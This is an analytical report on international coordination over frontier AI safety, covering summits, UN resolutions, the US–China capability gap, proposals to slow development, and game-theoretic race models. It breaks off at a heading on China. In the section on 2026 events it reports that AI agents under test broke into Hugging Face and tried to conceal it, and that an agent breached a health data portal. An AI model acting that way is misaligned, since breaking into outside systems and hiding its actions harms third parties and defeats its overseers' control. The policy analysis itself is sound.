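# Can states coordinate on frontier AI safety when they see the risks differently? The evidence from Bletchley, the UN General Assembly and after

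## What coordination on frontier AI safety means and who would have to take part

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. These models can write text and software, answer scientific questions and, if their developers connect them to other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model used in this last way is called an agent. A few companies build frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Governments began to discuss common safety rules for these models in earnest in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom. The signatories saw the danger differently then and still do. Whether they can coordinate anyway depends a good deal on what counts as coordination, which can range from signing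 the same text to giving up the right to build a certain kind of model.

Most of the dangers under discussion are either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made nearly the same distinction when she told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that an AI alert between Washington and Beijing might concern either accidents and unexpected behaviour during research or deliberate attacks. A government's risk perception is its view of what the dangers are, how likely they are and how serious they would be. A state that mainly fears misuse by its rivals will want different rules from one that fears loss of control.

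The instruments differ in how tightly they bind. A non-binding declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a political statement that creates no legal duty and no penalty for breach. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. Declarations can help establish a norm, but signatures alone are not enough, because the expectation has to survive the first time a signatory would gain by ignoring it.

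### Four levels of coordination

Shared statements are the least demanding level of coordination. Governments endorse the same description of a danger, as they did at Bletchley, but remain free to act as before.

Exchanging information requires more of a government, because it has to tell others things it might prefer to keep to itself. The current example is the incident channel, a line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. The United States proposed one to China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

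Common standards and tests let states measure models in the same way and accept one another's results. Much of this work falls to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In July 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed well below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. This is a modest example of coordination, since it involved two allies, one model and one kind of risk.

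The most demanding level is agreed limits on development, under which states would bind themselves not to build certain models, or to build them more slowly. The examples at this level are proposals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies and governments to "pace" the frontier, but he also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

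Whether coordination is feasible therefore depends on the level. A government gives up very little by signing a statement, but limiting development may mean giving up something it badly wants. A limit would also need verification, a means of checking that the other side is keeping the agreement. States can cooperate at one level without having done so at the one before. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and seventeen months later their institutes were testing Kimi K3 together. Each piece of evidence in the following sections therefore bears on a particular level, and success at one level is weak evidence about the next.

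### Who would have to take part

The list of American developers is short. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded to build models, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as technology giants that started building them later. He regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

China's list is much longer. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others maintain their own families of models. New entrants also come from unexpected industries. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the top three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul, writing about competition, counts this dispersal as partly a strength,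 but for coordination it looks more like a difficulty. Beijing would have to supervise a large and changing group of companies, whereas rules that bound three companies would cover most of the American frontier.

Model rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An agreement that named companies or models would soon be out of date, and one that covered only "the frontier" in the strict sense could stop covering a model within weeks even though the model had become no safer.

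Counting only two countries is a slight simplification. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and France has Mistral AI. But Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's capabilities index, while OpenAI's o3, released the month before, scored about 147.

States that supply chips matter because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, and few places can make them. American firms, led by Nvidia, design most of the leading ones. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that a limited supply of advanced chips and memory now holds China back more than talent, data or electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s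 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also reports a gap in performance per chip, listing Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) in a low-precision format and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 petaflops for running trained models.

This gives chip suppliers leverage over AI development that signing a summit statement does not, though that leverage may be weakening, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. But Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases in autumn 2026 because it had less access to advanced processors after Washington tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms.

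Most of the 193 members of the United Nations neither build frontier models nor supply the chips, but they use AI, in some cases more widely than the countries that build it. Drawing on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, The Next Web (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. These states cannot slow frontier development by restricting their own AI work, but they have votes in the General Assembly and markets that developers want. Some also host data centres, which makes their role closer to that of the chip suppliers than their lack of a leading domestic AI company would suggest.

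### How far apart the United States and China are

The gap between the two leading countries matters most when states try to agree on limits. A government that is ahead will ask how much of its lead it would lose in a slowdown, and one that is behind may suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

The latest scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining many tests into one number, date from 27 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best public American model, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware, which reported the scores, notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. Part of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the change in method.

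Points are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert them into time by looking up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. CAISI did this in July 2026 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the month before, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In April CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in a table whose newest entries date from December 2025. In June David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lag at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Tom's Hardware suggests it could be up to nine months in late November if American defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's output, slow the Chinese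 developers further.

Some other published figures compare models with published weights (open models) to models without (closed models), wherever their makers are based. Epoch AI reports that open models have lagged by only four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of six to seven months, but only on cyber skills. Tom's Hardware appears to have mistaken this for a general gap.

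Other sources report hardly any gap between US and Chinese models. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* says that Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3% on 5 October, when DeepSeek's best score on a set of tests called LiveBench was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. These numbers do not really contradict a lag of many months, because scores bunch together when every strong model answers most questions correctly, and a small difference can then represent a lot of work. The same LiveBench ranking had only three Chinese models in its top 15, and the Bloomberg analyst cautioned that such rankings shift.

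CAISI's measurements may also not be neutral, because it is an agency of one of the two competitors. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that it found the gap widening in the spring while Artificial Analysis found it holding steady. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with American models newer than the one CAISI matched it to.

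All of these comparisons use public releases, which probably understates China's lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely hold far better models in the meantime. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese models lag "by several months or more", and the data may not support a much more precise estimate. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag between public models in late 2026.

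A lead of that size is awkward for diplomacy. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talk of cooperation. In Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would make Americans comfortable with slowing down, and nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. The lag is also short enough that leaving China out would achieve little. If the lag holds, a dangerous capability in an American model will appear in a Chinese one within about a year, quite possibly in a form anyone can download.

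### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 the case for treating loss of control as an international problem rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments, but that year agents under test broke into real systems. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA, citing Reuters, calls a safety exercise, and they tried to conceal what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Domestic rules may not be enough in such cases, because the company whose model is involved can be based abroad. Calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards grew more urgent after the July hack, The Straits Times reports. By late September Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold an official AI dialogue, which they had discussed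 in May but not formalised.

### Chronology, November 2023 to November 2026

- 1 November 2023: 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe AI without a vote, meaning that no member asked for one.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
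- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts, again without a vote, a China-led resolution on capacity-building, that is, help for poorer countries to use and govern AI.
- 11 February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.
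- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face.
- Late September 2026: The United States and China agree to set up an incident channel after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- November 2026: A UN committee divides in a vote on AI governance.

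## Arguments for and against global norms, and the models behind them

Proposals for states to agree on rules for frontier AI predate the incidents of 2026, as do most of the objections. Supporters and critics responded within days to Amodei's September call to pace the frontier. It is a convenient place to start because it contains arguments for both sides.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

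Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar flaws and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

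Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, frontier companies would give teams of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for the other companies. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, sometimes with help from their governments. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Aditya Sinha reports in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that Amodei divides this third step into four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

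Only the third step would produce a global norm, and Amodei sets conditions on it besides his rule that the slowdown must not exceed the lead over China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and describes the third step as coordination with China while the United States maintains export controls.

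Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two, but public American models lead by only six to nine months. Unless unreleased models or export controls make the real lead much longer, a slowdown that long needs Chinese participation. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so international coordination will probably be necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

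### The case for global norms

A country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a model built elsewhere. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, argue that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of the large-scale risks. Models with published weights are an example, because nobody can recall the weights after release and users anywhere can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

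A country exposed to foreign models does not necessarily need common rules, though. It can also patch its software faster or screen orders for synthetic DNA, and Bengio and colleagues now treat such resilience as a separate research area because prevention has shown gaps. David Sacks prefers to rely on liability, which he thinks already makes developers pay for misaligned products. The New Indian Express points out that the July incident fits that view badly because the agents attacked third parties, not the developer's customers. Sinha accepts liability as the right instrument but adds that it works only after the damage is done. It looks weaker still between countries, since a victim may have to sue a foreign company in a foreign court.

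Another argument for global norms is that competition makes AI companies less cautious. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf, one of his harshest critics, agrees, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the worst outcomes are likely when a few unconstrained companies race for market share and investment. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have defined thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they share no common benchmark.

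Amodei himself supplies the main counterargument, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This may well happen among firms that recruit from the same pool of researchers, but there is no obvious equivalent that would put similar pressure on the US and Chinese governments.

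If only some states adopt rules, dangerous work may move to the others. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI therefore says that states must restrict the development of powerful AI globally, not just its deployment. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case where a country outside an agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. He notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which would leave members little time to react.

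The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. An agreement among those three would cover some 95% of capacity, so a norm could be effective for a while without being global. But Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and as it fell, more countries would have to take part for the norm to stay effective.

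The remaining argument is that states could save effort by sharing safety research and tests. Bengio and colleagues maintain that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to their document, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. This is good evidence that experts from rival companies can agree on what to study. But the claim excludes sensitive intellectual property, which could be a large exception. Anyone who seriously tests a rival's model for its ability to attack computer networks also learns how good the rival's cyberweapons might be. Shared testing is therefore likely to start with safety methods that reveal little, and it lends no direct support to limits on development.

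### The case against them

The most politically influential objection is that the cautious side loses its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei partly agrees. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei says a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and because these projects could come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

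Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories using AI. Drones also need minerals, components, energy and trained soldiers, however capable the model that guides them. An overwhelming American lead, he adds, could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe by more than its supporters think, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that racing is therefore in nobody's self-interest. These are reasonable doubts about how much the winner would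 gain, but they do not remove the problem, because governments decide whether to race based on what they believe they would gain.

Some critics fear that states will set rules before they know what to regulate. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models that went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A rule drafted at the start of that period would have been written for much weaker models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to that of a pause.

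Drafters can answer the objection by writing rules that expire or change, though this weakens the commitment. Anthropic's proposal for American legislation, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it, would have the authorities review the criteria at least once a year and eventually measure what models can do instead of computing power. For an international agreement, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, roughly the time it takes to build that data centre. He acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to lapse on a known date can spend the period preparing to advance quickly once they do.

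Others suspect that rules would entrench the companies that already lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established firms could afford to comply, and notes ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of Anthropic's June report, which warned about recursive self-improvement days after the company had reportedly filed for a share listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Both a Chinese university and an American conservative magazine have raised this suspicion, so it is likely to come up in any negotiation.

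Anthropic has a fairly good answer to the objection about compliance costs. Its proposed rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The New Indian Express adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be unusual if the company had captured the government. But Sinha also describes an international form of entrenchment that a revenue threshold would not prevent. Every measure in the essay for slowing China would also slow countries in third place, among which he counts India. When a proposal combines safety rules with export controls, middle powers have some reason to ask which of the two they are agreeing to.

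The objection about authoritarian states has two contradictory versions. Amodei puts coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments because he does not want those governments to build powerful AI first and doubts how well democracies could verify their compliance. China's *Global Times*, as Alberto quotes it, describes the same plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global Al governance system" and to preserve an American monopoly. A norm therefore loses support in Washington if it gives Beijing a real say, but will look to Beijing like a pretext for protecting that monopoly if it does not.

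One way around this is to avoid a common authority. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for a deal that would begin with the United States and China and leave each country to regulate its own companies. To make the deal hold, each side would place new computing capacity where the other could disable or destroy it, for instance American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This addresses the worry about a shared regulator, but letting a main rival disable or destroy that capacity seems even harder for governments to accept at present.

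Finally, some critics complain that declarations are unenforceable promises that take the place of real ones. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is pessimistic about binding agreements too. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and says the technology to verify a halt does not yet exist.

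Supporters of voluntary steps see them as a beginning. The Korea Times sketches a path from pledges between companies to independent evaluation and then to binding rules with an international enforcement body. Amodei says companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation, which is slower, proceeds. He made a voluntary commitment on evaluators in September and followed it with an outline for legislation in November, so in his case voluntary action did not replace support for binding rules. But this is one company over about ten weeks, and a government that has signed a declaration may feel less pressure to go further.

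### A worked example with two states

Most of these disputes depend on how likely a state thinks a disaster is and how much it could gain by going ahead alone. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

Two states each choose to develop frontier AI either cautiously or fast. Each believes that every state that goes fast adds *p* to the probability of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 20. Before accounting for disaster, a state receives 3 if both are cautious, 5 if it goes fast against a cautious rival, 2 if both go fast, and −2 if it is cautious against a fast rival. Subtracting the expected loss from disaster gives the payoffs below.

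| The state's belief | Both cautious | Fast against a cautious rival | Both fast | Cautious against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any *p* | 3 | 5 − 20*p* | 2 − 40*p* | −2 − 20*p* |
| *p* = 5% | 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| *p* = 15% | 3 | 2 | −4 | −5 |
| *p* = 25% | 3 | 0 | −8 | −7 |

If the rival is cautious, going fast is better when 5 − 20*p* is more than 3, which is true when *p* is below 10%. If the rival goes fast, going fast is better when 2 − 40*p* is more than −2 − 20*p*, which is true when *p* is below 20%. A state that puts *p* below 10% therefore goes fast whatever its rival does. Between 10% and 20% it does best to match its rival, and above 20% it is cautious whatever its rival does.

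Two states that both put the risk at 5% are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. They race and get 0 each, although joint caution would have given each 3. Two states that both put it at 15% have a problem of trust instead. Once both are cautious, or both are racing, neither wants to change course. With these payoffs, each should choose caution only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

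If a state at 15% faces one at 5%, and each knows what the other believes, the 5% state goes fast regardless. The 15% state expects this and goes fast too, because −4 is better than −5. Both race, even though each, by its own beliefs, would prefer joint caution. The sceptical state can want the agreement without sharing its rival's fears, as long as it expects the rival to race otherwise.

Greater alarm in one state can therefore make the other less interested in a deal. If the 15% state were instead at 25%, it would be cautious whatever happened. The sceptic could then go fast alone and get 4 by its own reckoning, more than the 3 it would get from an agreement. A government that announces it will slow down regardless may be in this position, and Lifland's plan avoids it only by keeping the threat to resume.

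Enforcement can partly substitute for shared belief. Suppose a state that goes fast while its rival is cautious is certain to face a penalty. Against a cautious rival, the state that puts the danger at 5% gains 1 by going fast (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), so any penalty above 1 makes caution its better choice. The state that puts the danger at 15% already prefers caution when its rival is cautious. Joint caution is then stable, even though the two states' estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of three.

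The penalty has to be larger if the sceptic is more sceptical, rising to 2 for a state that sees no risk at all. It also has to be larger if detection is uncertain, so with an even chance of being caught, the 5% state needs a penalty above 2 to face the same expected loss. The penalty does not rule out a race, because each state would still choose speed if it expected the other to. With a sure penalty of 2, the 5% state should choose caution only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will. That confidence has to come from some exchange of information or a history of kept promises.

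### Published models of the race

The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins as long as the outcome is safe, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

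Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has a safety level of *s* and a capability lead of *g*. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*, which is also roughly what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* × enmity is no greater than *g*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

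Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The information in their model concerns who is ahead, so the finding does not count against every exchange of information between governments, such as an incident channel that carries warnings about accidents. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, later examined the role of information between states. The earlier model's formula for the leader's safety already suggests that much depends on what the rivals learn, because the leader can take more care when it knows its lead is large than when it knows its lead is small.

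All the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* agree on how dangerous the technology is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops part of that assumption by letting each state believe that its own safety measures are better than its rival's. The advantage of moving first then has two parts. The first is the ordinary expected profit, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of handling it safely, minus the investment. The second is the damage from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the state's estimate of its own chance of building the system safely and its estimate of its rival's. This second part is zero if the two estimates are equal. If a state puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 70%, a disaster that does 100 units of damage adds 20 to the value of moving first.

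In that situation, a greater danger is a stronger reason to race. Amodei's remark that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing follows this pattern, and Chinese officials could presumably say something similar about the American companies whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Persuading both governments that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough, because each would also have to doubt that it would develop AI more safely than the other.

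*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more recent model that names the situations in the worked example. The New Indian Express attributes the paper to researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each weighs the harm from a catastrophe against what it expects from the race. The results depend on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Preemption" both race, even if they accept that a race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. In "Trust" both prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will exploit it. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to close the gap.

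Sinha reads Amodei's essay as a response to Subversion, since Amodei assumes that China will not stop and wants to hold it back with export controls. In the model, Sinha writes, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. He also notes that statements such as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" amount to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for rational agreement. Both points follow from how the model is built and do not show that export controls fail in practice. A real shortage of chips also affects how fast the laggard can develop AI.

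*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 of winning the race before breaking an agreement made sense. It assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination and values victory at no more than 1.5 times what a state has under the agreement. Counting defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing roughly reproduces the figure: a 74% chance of winning, multiplied by 0.9 and by 1.5, comes to about 1, the value of keeping the agreement. According to the paper, the value of victory could lie between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. At 2, the same calculation requires a 56% chance of winning, and at 10 only 11%. Whether an agreement looks stable therefore depends largely on how much each government values victory, which nobody knows.

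Different kinds of coordination on AI also correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is game theory's name for the trust problem facing the two 15% states. It treats standard-setting as a game in which the sides mainly need to make the same choice. If this classification is roughly right, common tests need less enforcement than limits on development do.

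### Experiments with a shared threshold

Economists have used laboratory games played for money to study a problem related to an AI race. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play in groups of ten. Each player could keep money or pay into a common fund, and if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a loss. Beforehand, the players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding. In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 units. In another, it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the players learned its value only after they had paid.

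With a known threshold, the fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain. If a group has contributed 149 units and needs 150, a player can prevent the disaster by giving one more. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, so the player is tempted to keep the money. In a 2014 follow-up study, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found a dividing line between small uncertainty, where groups often avoided the disaster, and large uncertainty, where they almost always failed.

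Frontier AI looks more like the uncertain version of the climate game, since nobody can say at which capability a model becomes uncontrollable. This uncertainty is an argument for common tests with agreed warning levels, which would give states a definite limit to stay below even if the true threshold remained unknown. But an agreed limit would help only if states believed it was related to the danger. AI also differs from the climate game because the game's outcome depends on everyone's combined efforts, whereas one careless developer might cause an AI disaster however careful the others were.

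Experiments in which students play for small sums can show how people respond to particular incentives with everything else held constant, and that people who exchange pledges in good faith may still fail to act on them. They cannot show how a government would behave when it has intelligence services, domestic opponents, decades of dealings with the same rival and the power to impose tariffs on a partner who cheats. They also do not test what happens when players see the risks differently, because the experimenters gave every player the same description of the danger and no player had reason to doubt it.

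## How governments describe AI risk

In published models of an AI race, the outcome depends heavily on how dangerous each state believes the technology to be. No government publishes a probability of disaster, so outsiders have to infer its view from laws, strategies, guidance and speeches. These commit a government to different degrees. Laws are binding and usually take years to pass. Guidance can go further than law because nobody has to follow it, and a president can contradict a speech within days of giving it.

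### The American position

The Trump administration set out its domestic policy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan gives instructions to federal agencies and places no duties on developers. Agencies are to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, chiefly whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to fund research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. The federal standards agency is also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. The plan treats misuse as the main danger and loss of control mostly as a research problem.

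Some American states go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model evading its developer's control. But the federal government conducts foreign policy, and its message abroad has been hostile to common rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

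A year later, on 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the Council in nearly the same words that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Trump had used "superintelligence" to mean AI in his UN speech the day before. Kratsios wanted each country to legislate for its own people. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said international bodies should share best practices that help countries build domestic capacity. He warned that dialogue at the UN and elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

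In the same week as the UN speeches, American and Chinese officials were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is compatible with Washington's objection to rules that somebody else might write, because an incident channel passes on warnings without giving any outside body power over American companies or affecting the American lead. The objection leaves room for exchanging information and perhaps for some common tests.

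Trump's own statements about AI risk are harder to reconcile with an alert system. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that he has called AI risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and that he told the UN that people who once predicted death from global warming now say AI will kill everyone. A government that believed this of every AI risk would have little reason to want a warning line to Beijing. But in the same speech, Trump promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Most likely, he dismisses predictions of extinction while officials under him take cyberattacks and accidents seriously, so his speeches alone would be a misleading guide to what his government is willing to discuss.

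### China's framework and its binding rules

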